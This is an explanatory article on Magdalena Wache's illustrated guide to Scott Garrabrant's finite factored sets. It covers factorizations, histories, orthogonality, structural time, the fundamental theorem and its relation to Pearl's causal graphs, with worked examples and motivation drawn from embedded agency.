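# "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures": Magdalena Wache's illustrated guide to Scott Garrabrant's theory of time and causality

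## What the guide is and the problem behind it

*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* is Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction to a mathematical theory of time and causality. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the theory in 2021. Its central object, the finite factored set, is a finite set of possible outcomes together with a way of writing that set as a product, much as one writes 6 as 2 × 3. This structure determines which properties of the outcomes come before others, and sometimes one can infer that order from a table of probabilities alone. Wache posted the guide on 11 December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that carry much of the informal literature on AI alignment. It takes about 15 minutes to read and presents no new theorem.

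The post came out of a workshop on distillation, which here means rewriting somebody's research so that more people can follow it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth led the workshop at SERI MATS, now called MATS, a training programme that Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe as offering education and research mentorship to people entering AI safety. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's diary, probably covers the same round of workshops. In the third week, Wentworth told everyone to pick a mathematical idea whose individual words they knew but which they could not yet grasp as a whole. They had to draft an explanation by Wednesday, hear from a partner what mental picture it produced, and post the result online. The diary does not mention Wache, but her guide fits the assignment closely. A later comment on *Call for Distillers*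 complains that such exercises lowered the average quality of distillations, because most of the people writing them were still learning how. Wache, however, had feedback from Garrabrant, among others.

### What Pearl's graphs can recover from data

Garrabrant offers his theory as an alternative to the approach in computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2000), and Wache explains it by constantly comparing it with Pearl's. Pearl's causal graphs have a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. The slides of Garrabrant's 2021 talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, show a standard example in which the season influences whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these wets the ground, and wet ground is slippery.

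Independence connects a graph to data. Two variables A and B are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, so that P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B). They are conditionally independent given C if the same holds for each value of C: P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C). Sprinkler and rain are dependent because both depend on the season, but within a single season they are independent. If we then consider only the days in that season when the ground was wet, they become dependent again, because rain is the likely explanation if the sprinkler was off.

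Pearl's rule for reading conditional independence off a graph is d-separation. It applies to every path between two nodes A and B, regardless of which way the arrows point. Conditioning on C blocks a path that runs through C as a chain (A → C → B) or as a fork (A ← C → B). A path where two arrows meet head to head at C (A → C ← B) is blocked unless we condition on C or on anything that C causes. If every path is blocked, A and B are d-separated, and they are conditionally independent in every distribution that the graph can generate.

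The head-to-head case makes causal inference possible because it produces a pattern of independences that chains and forks do not. Rohin Shah (2021) explains in the *Alignment Newsletter* that for some graphs, observational data is enough to recover every arrow. More often, a researcher recovers much of the structure but remains unsure about the direction of some edges.

All this also depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than from a numerical coincidence. Without it, no data could rule out a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph can generate any distribution. Faithfulness can fail. Suppose a contraceptive pill raises the risk of blood clots directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancies, which raise the risk too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill and clots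 would look unrelated, and a researcher who assumed faithfulness would wrongly leave out the arrow between them. The usual defence is that exact cancellation needs finely tuned probabilities, and even a slight change in them would break it.

Garrabrant's theory relies on the same kind of assumption. In Filan's podcast interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that his framework and Pearl's both assume that probabilities are "in general position", free of special coincidences, and that a probability of exactly one half counts as a coincidence. He admits that excluding this is uncomfortable, because a reasoner with no information about two options will often give each of them exactly one half.

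Pearl's method does not give a causal direction when the data cover only two dependent variables. Say it rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The pavement is then wet on 26% of days. You would get the same table of probabilities by first making the pavement wet with probability 26%, then making it rain on about 69% of the wet days and 3% of the others. People know that wet pavements don't cause rain, but they can't learn this from the table. A hidden common cause could also produce the same figures. Wache draws all three graphs for a pair of dependent bits, to show where a user of causal graphs would normally have to stop.

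### A list of variables that somebody has already chosen

On one slide of the talk, Garrabrant calls Pearl's work both "really really awesome" and "cheating". His objection, set out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), is that Pearl's method infers causes from statistics plus a list of variables, though people tend to describe it as using statistics alone. Its conclusions depend heavily on that list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason impeccably and still be using variables that divide up the situation wrongly. Garrabrant wants a reasoner to be able to discover this kind of mistake.

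An example he adapts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much depends on the list. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently of that, either blue or green, and 90% of symbols are blue. A symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. A person who records number and colour finds no connection between them. If they record number and grueness instead, they have the same information about every symbol, but they see a strong connection, because 90% of the ones are grue and only 10% of the zeros are, and they may look for a cause.

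As a remedy, Garrabrant considers starting without a list of variables. He takes the set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, and allows every variable that can be defined on it. Each variable corresponds to a partition, a way of dividing the outcomes into non-overlapping groups. The number of partitions grows quickly, from 15 for two bits, which have four possible outcomes, to 4,140 for three bits, which have eight. A bigger problem is that many of these variables are functions of one another, as grueness is a function of number and colour. The part of Pearl's theory that infers causes from observation works badly with such variables, so Garrabrant replaced the graphs with a theory built on partitions.

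Determinism is less clearly the main disagreement with Pearl than the paper suggests. When Filan pressed him on this, Garrabrant wavered and then named a different one, "variable non-realism", the view that there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content". On this view, if A and A′ always take the same value, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to, whereas in Pearl's picture it does. For example, a heating system may respond to its own thermometer and ignore a second one on the wall, however well the two agree, and one could find out by breaking the second. Garrabrant could reply that if one thermometer might break, the two are not copies, because they differ in some outcomes. That seems right, but it means that the initial set of outcomes has to include the breakages, so the modeller makes some of the choices when picking outcomes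 that Pearl's approach makes when picking variables.

### Agents that predict each other

Garrabrant came to the problem through his work in agent foundations, not through statistics. Agent foundations is the attempt to find mathematical models of agency good enough to help with the risk that a powerful AI pursues goals nobody wanted. *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* describes the complaint behind the field, which is that the usual models treat an agent as unchanging, indivisible and connected to its environment through fixed channels, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Researchers call the study of such real agents embedded agency.

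Embedded agents make trouble for ordinary ideas of before and after. Garrabrant introduced his theory in the essay *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021), where he writes that "agency is time travel". An agent models the consequences of an action and acts because of them, so in a sense the later event brings about the earlier one. The problem is sharper in Newcomb's problem, where a very good predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box, which visibly contains $1,000. The predictor physically fills the boxes first, but when you are deciding what to take, it is tempting to treat your choice as coming first. A similar difficulty arises when two programs read each other's source code and each cooperates once it can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's.

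Garrabrant hoped to undo these loops by distinguishing a thing from a coarser description of it. The agent's rough model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the consequences in full detail come after it, so the order is no longer circular. In the interview with Filan, he is more careful about where this is needed. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is opaque to you, there is no loop, only a logical order that runs opposite to the physical one. A loop arises when you can partly simulate the predictor as it simulates you. Your computation cannot contain a complete copy of itself, so the version of yourself that you see in the simulation has to be coarser.

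Causal graphs handle this badly, as *Saving Time* explains. A coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, but every one of the loops needs the opposite order. We could draw the path from coarse to detailed, but then anyone could add a second copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one. The copy carries no new information, and nothing prevents the two copies from switching places. Factored sets avoid this problem because a coarser description is never later than a finer one.

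Filan objected that a prediction can be wrong, and a wrong prediction is not a coarse version of what happens. Garrabrant conceded this but answered that determinism is still useful in high-level models. For example, two calculators are physically separate objects, but for most purposes one treats their answers as the same fact. This helps with reliable predictors and copies. It helps much less with an ordinary person guessing an opponent's next chess move, although Garrabrant wanted the idea to cover any agent making a decision.

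In the last part of his paper, Garrabrant lists uses in embedded agency and warns that some of the ideas will very likely be dead ends. The most developed is a definition of observation. An agent observes an event E if its choice does not affect whether E holds and, supposing E does not hold, its choice does not affect anything it cares about. The agent can then safely act as though E were true. By this definition, someone who faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes does not observe what is in them, even though the money is visible, because the contents depend on the choice. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor rewards you only if you are the sort of person who would pay on tails. When you see tails, you do not observe it in Garrabrant's sense, because your policy affects what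 happens on heads.

Another proposal concerns counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the underlying facts are two separate bits, and someone asks what would follow if they had matched. Changing either bit would make them match, so the question is ambiguous about which one to change. Garrabrant calls a property "counterfactable" when its value determines all the underlying facts it depends on, which rules out this ambiguity. He also suggests a weaker version that allows the ambiguity as long as it does not affect the things one cares about.

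Garrabrant was not sure how much of this bears on AI risk. He told Filan that he had "opinions in both directions" about the usefulness of such work. His strongest argument for it was that a theory that can distinguish blue from grue might one day help people work out which concepts a neural network uses, since the network's individual neurons may divide things up as unnaturally as grue does.

### How Wache teaches it, and how readers took it

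People who heard the theory early on wanted pictures. Filan asked in the chat during the 2021 talk whether finite factored sets had any (Bensinger and Garrabrant, 2021), and he complained on the podcast that there were few. Garrabrant replied that a factored set drawn as a graph would just be unconnected nodes, and that there are too many variables definable on them to draw.

Wache gets round this by keeping the sets tiny and drawing partitions in two ways. In one, the elements are dots and a ring encloses each group. In the other, they are small shapes grouped by colour (blue or orange), shape (square or circle) or fill (filled or empty). Once the sets grow to eight elements, Wache combines the two, using these features for the basic properties and red rings for the property under study, so that readers can easily tell them apart. Short exercises follow nearly every definition, with the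 answers further down the page after a blank space. Several are trick questions, such as a pair of partitions that looks like a factorization but isn't, because there is no orange star.

Wache also pairs each new notion with its closest counterpart in Pearl's theory, which is a great help mainly to readers who already know causal graphs. The one large omission is conditional orthogonality, the counterpart of d-separation. Wache leaves it undefined "to keep things simple" and links to Garrabrant's definition, although the theorem that the guide presents as his central result is about conditional orthogonality. Someone who reads only the guide therefore learns what the theorem is for but cannot check any case of it that involves conditioning.

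The post did well. LessWrong's moderators curated it, meaning they selected it for wider attention, and Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* sequence includes it under "Applications and Discussion". In July 2026, LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page showed 189 points for the post, 157 for the transcript of Garrabrant's talk, and between 21 and 36 for each of the posts that contain the proofs. The transcript drew far more comments than the post, 97 to 35. On the Alignment Forum, which has fewer and more specialised voters, the two had almost equal scores, 56 and 54.

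Kave, the moderator who curated the guide, praised the exercises for being easy enough to help a reader remember a definition without interrupting the reading. The pictures led kave to think of a factored set as a box with several dimensions. But they "became less helpful" towards the end, and kave came away with a weaker feel for the part on causal inference, where the guide makes its boldest claim. Kave was also unsure about describing the theory in terms of causes, when Garrabrant's paper describes it in terms of time.

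Wache only briefly addresses why Garrabrant built the theory. In the closing notes, Wache writes that factored sets look useful for talking about embedded agency, decision theory and the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, but mentions not having "looked closely" at applications to alignment.

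## Factoring a set, and reading history and time from the factors

Wache begins with sets small enough to draw, such as one with four elements: a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle. Colour is one partition of this set, with the blue elements in one part and the orange elements in the other, and shape is another partition. No part may be empty. One can also think of a partition as a question about an element, with one part for each possible answer.

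A factorization of a set is a collection of nontrivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element. A partition is trivial if it has only one part. Colour and shape factor the four-element set because there is exactly one element for each combination of a colour and a shape.

In the guide's trick question, three shapes and two colours make six combinations, but the picture has no orange star or orange circle, so shape and colour do not factor that set. Similarly, suit and rank factor a pack of 52 cards, but if you lose the queen of spades, they no longer factor the remaining 51, because no card has that combination.

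A factorization can't include trivial partitions, which have only one part. Such a partition doesn't distinguish between any elements, so including it would be as redundant as the 1 in 6 = 2 × 3 × 1. Garrabrant also uses "trivial" in a different sense when he refers to the trivial factorization of a set. For a set with at least two elements, this factorization has a single factor, the partition that puts each element in its own part.

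In the talk transcript on LessWrong, Garrabrant says that a partition presents a set as separate pieces put side by side, while a factorization presents it as a product. If we describe each element by listing the part it lies in for every factor, each element gets its own list and every possible list belongs to some element, so the size of the set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors. A listener remarked that partitions are easy to invent and factorizations less so. It is often simpler to start with the factors and take every combination of their parts as the set.

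All the parts of a factor must also have the same size, since each part contains one element for every combination of parts of the other factors. But equal sizes are not enough. Suppose we split the numbers 1 to 6 into the halves {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and also into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Each split has parts of equal size, and the numbers of parts multiply to 2 × 3 = 6, but the first half and the first pair share two numbers, 1 and 2, instead of one.

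### Where the analogy with whole numbers stops

The guide compares factoring a set with factoring the number of its elements. A set of six elements can have a single factor with six parts, or two factors, one with two parts and the other with three, which matches 6 and 2 × 3. If the size is prime, the only factorization is the trivial one, whose single factor puts each element in its own part, because the number of parts in a factor must divide the size of the set and cannot be 1.

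The counts, however, are very different, because it matters which elements go where. Garrabrant finds 4 factorizations for a set of four elements, 61 for six and 1,681 for eight. We can factor six elements as 2 × 3 by arranging them in a grid with two rows and three columns. The rows are the parts of one factor and the columns are the parts of the other. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change either partition, so each factorization appears in 2 × 6 = 12 grids. That gives 720 / 12 = 60 factorizations, and the trivial one makes 61. For eight elements, the same method gives 840 factorizations of the form 2 × 4 and 840 of the form 2 × 2 × 2, plus the trivial one.

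The count is 1 whenever the number of elements is prime, and over 13 million for twelve elements. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to check whether a sequence has been studied, had no entry for these numbers. He added one in April 2021.

### The history of a partition

The guide's main example has eight elements, one for each combination of colour (blue or orange), shape (square or circle) and fill (filled or empty). These three properties are the factors. Wache draws red rings that divide the elements into two parts, a₁ and a₂, and asks what you would need to know about an element to tell which part it is in. Fill makes no difference. A blue element is in a₂ whatever its shape, but an orange element could be in either part, depending on its shape, so you need both colour and shape to be sure in every case.

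Those two factors are the partition's history. In general, the history of a partition A, written h(A), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of A an element lies in, so any two elements that agree on all of those factors lie in the same part.

If the rings separate the blue elements from the orange ones, the partition is the colour factor itself, and its history is colour alone. The history of any factor is only that factor. If one ring surrounds everything, the history is empty, because you already know which ring the element is in. The partition that needs both colour and shape could not be a factor in any factorization, because its parts differ in size, with two elements in a₁ and six in a₂.

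It isn't obvious that there is always a smallest sufficient set. There might be two different sets of factors that both suffice, with nothing to spare in either. Garrabrant rules this out by showing that if two sets of factors G and H are each sufficient for A, then the factors they have in common are sufficient too. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any two elements s and t that agree on every factor common to G and H.
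2. Build a hybrid element r, which matches s on every factor in G and matches t on all the others. There is such an element because a factorization has one for every combination of parts.
3. Since r agrees with s on all of G, and G is sufficient, r and s lie in the same part of A.
4. Since r agrees with t on all of H, r and t lie in the same part of A as well. (For a factor of H outside G, r matches t by construction. For a factor in both, r matches s, and s agrees with t.)
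5. So s and t lie in the same part of A, which is what we needed.

The full set of factors is always sufficient, and a finite set of factors has only finitely many subsets. We can therefore intersect the sufficient subsets until we reach the smallest one.

The argument depends on the hybrid in step 2, which may not exist without a factorization. Take the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and Z be X XOR Y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If we tried to use all three as factors, you could work out X from {X} or from {Y, Z}. But the intersection of those two sets is empty, and you can't work out X from an empty set of factors. X, Y and Z are not a factorization, because no string has, for example, X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1.

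*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same notion of history but starts with the product. An outcome is a list of values, one for each background variable, and every other variable is a function of these. The history of a variable is the set of background variables it depends on, which the paper describes as its "sources of randomness".

### Orthogonality and before

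Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. A partition A is before a partition C if every factor in h(A) is also in h(C), and strictly before C if h(C) also contains at least one more factor. In one of the guide's exercises, one partition's history contains colour and shape, and another's contains colour and fill. They are not orthogonal because they share colour, and neither is before the other because each history contains a factor the other lacks. In another exercise, a partition whose history contains colour and shape is strictly before one whose history contains all three factors. Two different partitions can have the same history, and then each is before the other but neither is strictly before.

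Garrabrant's talk has a larger example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The elements of the set are all the possible runs of the game from a starting board of fixed size, and each cell on the starting board has one factor, which records whether that cell was alive. In the slides that accompany the LessWrong transcript, the history of a cell's state after t steps is the square of starting cells that extends t cells from it in every direction, which contains 9 cells after one step and 25 after two.

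One cell's state is strictly before another's if it comes at an earlier step and the cells are no further apart, in rows or in columns, than the number of steps between the states. Two states are orthogonal if their squares don't overlap. Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, the regions of space and time from which a signal could have reached a given event. The order in this example matches the ordinary order of events, which makes it the most persuasive example for calling the order time.

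Two facts about histories do most of the work in later proofs. The first concerns two partitions taken together, meaning the partition that makes every distinction either of them makes. Its history is the union of their histories:

h(A and C together) = h(A) ∪ h(C)

This is because the factors you need to know both answers are exactly those you need for one or the other. The other fact is that if you can compute D from A and C, then h(D) lies inside h(A) ∪ h(C), because any factors that settle both A and C also settle D. h(D) may be much smaller than that union. In the two-bit example with X and Y as factors, you can compute Y from X and Z, whose histories together contain both factors, but the history of Y is just {Y}.

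It follows that a coarser partition is never strictly after a finer one, the property Garrabrant wanted for abstract descriptions. It also follows that if D is orthogonal to A and to C, it is orthogonal to the two together. Only the trivial partition is orthogonal to itself, since only an empty history shares no factor with itself.

### Four factorizations of the same two bits

The order depends on the factorization, and the set of two-bit strings is small enough to check every case. There are only three ways to divide its four elements into two pairs: X, Y and Z. Any two of these form a factorization, which gives three factorizations. The fourth is the trivial factorization, whose single factor is labeled T in the table.

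| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Orthogonal | Strictly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | {T} | {T} | {T} | No pair | None |
| X, Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y | X and Y are before Z |
| X, Z | {X} | {X, Z} | {Z} | X and Z | X and Z are before Y |
| Y, Z | {Y, Z} | {Y} | {Z} | Y and Z | Y and Z are before X |

The order of the three partitions depends on the factorization, even though the strings and partitions stay the same. The first bit comes before the question of whether the bits match if the factors are X and Y, but after it if they are Y and Z. If T is the only factor, all three partitions have the same history. The set alone gives no reason to prefer one factorization, so choosing one adds a claim about how the strings came about. The guide later uses probabilities to choose between factorizations.

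X and Y look more basic than Z only because our notation writes each string as its first bit followed by its second. If we wrote each string as its first bit followed by Z, we would have to calculate Y. Goodman's example has the same symmetry, because colour is a function of number and grueness, just as grueness is a function of number and colour.

The order is also coarse. With X and Y as factors, the trivial partition has an empty history, X and Y each have one factor in their history, and the other 12 of the 15 partitions have both. "Is the string 00?" and "Do the bits match?" are therefore simultaneous, although the answer to one doesn't always determine the answer to the other.

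### Time defined from orthogonality

The definitions of time and orthogonality so far both use histories. Garrabrant also proves that A is before C exactly when every partition orthogonal to C is also orthogonal to A, so you can define time from orthogonality alone.

If h(A) lies inside h(C), then every partition orthogonal to C is also orthogonal to A, because a history that shares no factor with h(C) shares none with h(A). For the other direction, suppose h(A) contains a factor b that h(C) does not. The history of b is {b}, so b is orthogonal to C but not to A, and the condition fails. For example, when X and Y are the factors, Y is orthogonal to X but not to Z, so Z is not before X. Only the trivial partition is orthogonal to Z, and it is orthogonal to everything, so every partition is before Z.

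Equivalently, anything connected with the earlier partition is also connected with the later one. Garrabrant thinks this is a natural way to understand time and is interesting beyond factored sets. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the result again in their own terms, using the name "structural time". They say the result justifies the name philosophically, but leave the argument for this out of their paper. They also show that the order agrees with Pearl's where the two overlap. If you build the factors from a causal graph, one of the graph's variables is strictly before another exactly when the first is an ancestor of the second. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, adds that a graph's ancestor relation and its d-separations together determine the whole graph, so a theory that generalizes both can be said to generalize Pearl's.

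Garrabrant and colleagues also offer a more concrete reading, in which the values of the factors become known one at a time. If A is before C, they write, A's value will always be determined before C's or at the same time. I think this is right only if "determined" means that the factors revealed so far would settle the value in question whatever values those factors had taken.

The guide's eight-element set shows why. Shape is before the partition into a₁ and a₂, whose history is colour and shape. But if you learn the colour first and it is blue, you know that the element is in a₂ without knowing its shape.

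This order need not match clock time, either. Suppose somebody rolls six dice and posts the first three results online the next day. If the dice are the factors, the post depends on three of them and the full roll depends on all six, so the post is strictly before the roll, even though it was posted a day later. This follows from Garrabrant's view that a variable is nothing more than its information, since the post contains only the first three results. If the person might make a typing error, the error becomes another factor, so neither the post nor the roll is before the other.

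Garrabrant's shortest description of time in *Saving Time*, an essay on MIRI's site, is "time is causality". He expects there to be many systems of time, of which physical time is only one. A factored set describes one such system, in which one thing is earlier than another if it depends on only some of the basic facts the other depends on.

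## Conditioning, and the theorem that links factors to probability

All the histories so far assume that you know nothing about an element. If you already know something about it, you may need fewer factors or more. In the guide's eight-element set, you need colour and shape to place an element in a₁ or a₂. If you know that it is blue, you need nothing more, so the history given "blue" is empty. The history given "orange" contains only shape.

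The list gets longer when what you know links factors. Suppose the factors are two coins, X and Y, and you learn that they landed the same way. You can then find out how the first coin landed by looking at either coin. {X} and {Y} are each enough to determine the answer, but they have no factor in common, so there is no unique smallest set that determines it. If we chose {X} as the history of the first coin and {Y} as the history of the second, the coins would count as orthogonal, even though each now determines the other.

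Garrabrant avoids this with an extra requirement. A set of factors G is sufficient for a partition A given an event E if two things hold:

- Any two elements of E that agree on all the factors in G lie in the same part of A.
- If you combine the G values of one element of E with the remaining values of another, the resulting hybrid is also in E.

The history of A given E, written h(A | E), is the smallest set that meets both requirements. If E is the whole set, the second requirement holds automatically, because a factored set contains every possible hybrid.

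For the two coins, E contains only 00 and 11. The set {X} fails because taking the first bit from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, which is not in E. {Y} fails in the same way, and the empty set doesn't determine how the first coin landed. That leaves {X, Y}, so the history of the first coin now contains both coins, and so does the history of the second.

In effect, an event sorts the factors into blocks, tying together the factors within each block, and a conditional history always consists of whole blocks. If you toss three coins and learn that the first two match, those two form one block and the third coin forms another. The third coin's history is still just itself. Adding only the first coin to that history would break the second requirement, but adding both of the first two would not. Without conditioning, a sufficient set stays sufficient whatever factors you add.

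Two partitions A and D are orthogonal given a third partition C if, for every part c of C, h(A | c) and h(D | c) share no factor. The two coins are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given Z, because once we know whether the coins match or differ, each coin's result determines the other's. Conditioning can also make partitions orthogonal. Suppose one partition depends on colour and shape and another on colour and fill. They are orthogonal given colour, because the first then depends at most on shape and the second at most on fill. The coin example corresponds to head-to-head arrows in a causal graph, and the colour example corresponds to a fork.

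### The fundamental theorem

The theorem concerns probability distributions that make the factors independent of one another. In such a distribution, the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it lies in, one from each factor. Garrabrant proved that A and D are orthogonal given C if and only if, for every distribution of this kind and all parts a, d and c,

P(a and c) · P(d and c) = P(a and d and c) · P(c)

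This is the usual definition of conditional independence, multiplied out so that it still makes sense when c has probability zero.

Wache shortens the theorem to say that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent. Wache acknowledges in a footnote that this is a simplification and adds the map from the factored set to the observed outcomes, but still omits the condition that the variables be independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Orthogonal partitions do meet this condition, but two partitions can be independent in one particular distribution without being orthogonal.

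Two fair coins show how. With X and Y as factors, Z depends on both coins, so X and Z are not orthogonal. Let p be the probability that X is 0 and q the probability that Y is 0. Then

P(X = 0 and Z = 0) − P(X = 0) · P(Z = 0) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

Unless the first coin always lands the same way, this is zero only when q is one half. So X and Z are independent if the second coin is fair, but any bias in it makes them dependent.

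Garrabrant and colleagues also use this example, but they bias the wrong coin. They let X be 0 with probability 51% and conclude that X and Z are no longer independent. X and Z stay independent whatever the bias of X, as long as Y is fair. They become dependent if Y is the coin with the 51% chance of 0, because X and Y then match 51% of the time when X is 0 and 49% of the time when X is 1. The error doesn't affect their point that independence of this kind depends on exact numbers rather than on how the process works.

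Encryption relies on the same coincidence. If you XOR a message with a string of fair random bits, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the result alone or from the random bits alone, but can read it with both. A variable can therefore be independent of two others separately but not together, which is impossible with orthogonality.

Therefore, no factored set can match all the independences among two fair coins. If X and Y are the coins and Z is whether they match, then any two of the three are independent, so any two would have to be orthogonal. X would then be orthogonal to Y and Z together. Since Y and Z determine X, X would be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only for a trivial partition, and X is not trivial. Garrabrant had hoped to infer causal order among logical statements from the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to them. He calls this result a major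 obstacle, because four equally likely outcomes would probably be common in that setting.

Such coincidences are fragile. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if two partitions are independent but not orthogonal, an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can make them dependent while keeping the factors independent. The theorem doesn't rule out that a given dataset comes from one of these special distributions, so inferring orthogonality from a single table of probabilities requires an assumption like faithfulness.

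### Why the theorem holds

Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. It assigns a different letter to each part of each factor and represents each element by the product of the letters for the parts it lies in. An event's characteristic polynomial is the sum of the products for all its elements. Replacing each letter with the probability of its part, in a distribution that makes the factors independent, gives the probability of the event.

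This example uses the two-bit strings again, but with X and Z as the factors. The parts of X are x₀ and x₁, and the parts of Z are z₀ and z₁.

| Event | Strings | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | 00, 01, 10, 11 | (x₀ + x₁)(z₀ + z₁) |
| X = 0 | 00, 01 | x₀(z₀ + z₁) |
| Z = 0 | 00, 11 | z₀(x₀ + x₁) |
| Y = 0 | 00, 10 | x₀z₀ + x₁z₁ |
| X = 0 and Z = 0 | 00 | x₀z₀ |
| X = 0 and Y = 0 | 00 | x₀z₀ |

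Without conditioning, two partitions are orthogonal if, for any part A of one and any part B of the other, the polynomial of A times the polynomial of B equals the polynomial of their overlap times the polynomial of the whole set. For X = 0 and Z = 0, both products are x₀z₀(x₀ + x₁)(z₀ + z₁), and the other values work the same way.

For X = 0 and Y = 0, cancelling the common factors of the two products leaves x₀z₀ + x₁z₁ on one side and x₀z₀ + x₁z₀ on the other. These are different polynomials, although their values are equal when z₀ and z₁ are both one half, which is the fair-coin coincidence again. The proof can compare polynomials instead of numbers because the theorem covers all distributions.

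The easier direction assumes that A and D are orthogonal given C. Let G be the history of A given some part c of C. Since c doesn't tie the factors in G to the others, the polynomial for c is a product of two pieces, one using only the letters of G and the other using only the remaining letters. Adding the condition a changes only the first piece, and adding d changes only the second. Both sides of the independence equation are therefore products of the same four pieces, so they are equal whatever numbers we substitute for the letters.

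For the other direction, suppose the equation holds in every distribution that makes the factors independent. We can rescale any positive values of the letters into such a distribution, so the two sides agree for all positive values and must be identical polynomials. The polynomial of c therefore divides the product of the polynomials of "a and c" and "d and c", for every a and d.

The polynomial of c splits into pieces that can't be factored further, one for each block of factors that c ties together. For example, if the factors are two coins and c is the event that they match, the polynomial is x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, which doesn't split, so the coins form a single block. If such a piece divides a product of two polynomials, it must divide one of them. So each piece divides the polynomial of "a and c" for every a, or the polynomial of "d and c" for every d. If it divided neither polynomial for some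 a and some d, it couldn't divide their product.

In the first case, changing the values in that block while staying in c never moves an element from one part of A to another, so the block is not in A's history given c. In the second case, the block is not in D's history given c. No block is in both histories, so A and D are orthogonal given C.

### Comparison with causal graphs

Pearl's theory already had a theorem like this for d-separation, but it covers only the variables that are nodes in the graph. Garrabrant's version also covers any function of those variables. Garrabrant and colleagues develop the comparison in a paper that Wache mostly wrote. It lists Garrabrant, Wache and Mayer as equal contributors.

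The main example has a list of quantities, their mean, and a noisy reading of the mean. These could be the temperatures in ten rooms, the average temperature, and a slightly unreliable display of that average. If you know the average, learning the separate temperatures doesn't help you predict the display. Learning the average doesn't help either if you already know all ten temperatures, because you could calculate it from them. But the display does depend on the temperatures and their average.

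No causal graph with these three nodes has exactly these independences, because d-separation always satisfies a rule called the intersection axiom. If a graph separates the display from the temperatures given the average, and from the average given the temperatures, then it must separate the display from both of them without any conditioning. The obvious graph, temperatures → average → display, doesn't make the display independent of the average given the temperatures, since the arrow from the average to the display remains open when you condition on the temperatures. Faithfulness fails here for every choice of the numbers, so the usual defence that failures need fine tuning doesn't apply.

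Probabilities obey the intersection axiom when every combination of values is possible. Deterministic variables rule out some combinations. For example, ten rooms that are all at 20 degrees can't have an average temperature of 25.

A factored set represents the example with one factor for each room and one for the display's error. Given all the temperatures, the average has an empty history and the display's history is just the error, so they are orthogonal. Given only the average, the temperatures' history consists of the room factors, which now depend on one another because the average is fixed, and the display's history is again just the error. Without conditioning, the display's history also includes the room factors.

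Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. For each node, they create one factor for every combination of values its parents could have, and that factor records the value the node would take in that case. To find a node's actual value, you work out its parents' values and look up the matching factor.

For a single arrow from X to Y, this gives three factors: the value of X, the value Y takes if X is 0, and the value Y takes if X is 1. Each factor has two possible values, so the set has eight elements.

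| X | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Actual Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The history of X contains only the first factor, so X is strictly before Y, which matches the arrow. The history of Z contains all three factors, because changing any one of them alone changes Z in at least one row. X and Z are therefore not orthogonal in this model.

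In the rain example, the factors are whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. A factored set built from the opposite arrow can produce the same table, so translating graphs into factored sets doesn't by itself determine the arrow's direction.

In general, two groups of nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are orthogonal in the factored set built from it, and the same holds with conditioning. Pearl's theorem is therefore a special case of Garrabrant's. However, the factored set can be much larger than the graph's set of possible outcomes. If the season in the sprinkler example has two values, the graph has five binary nodes and 32 possible outcomes, but the factored set needs 11 factors and has 2,048 elements. A node with ten binary parents would need 1,024 factors of its own.

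### Infinitely many values or factors

The original theorem covers only finite sets. Garrabrant conjectured that it would extend to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but doubted that it would hold for infinitely many factors. He cared about the infinite case partly because it might let the theory describe continuous time.

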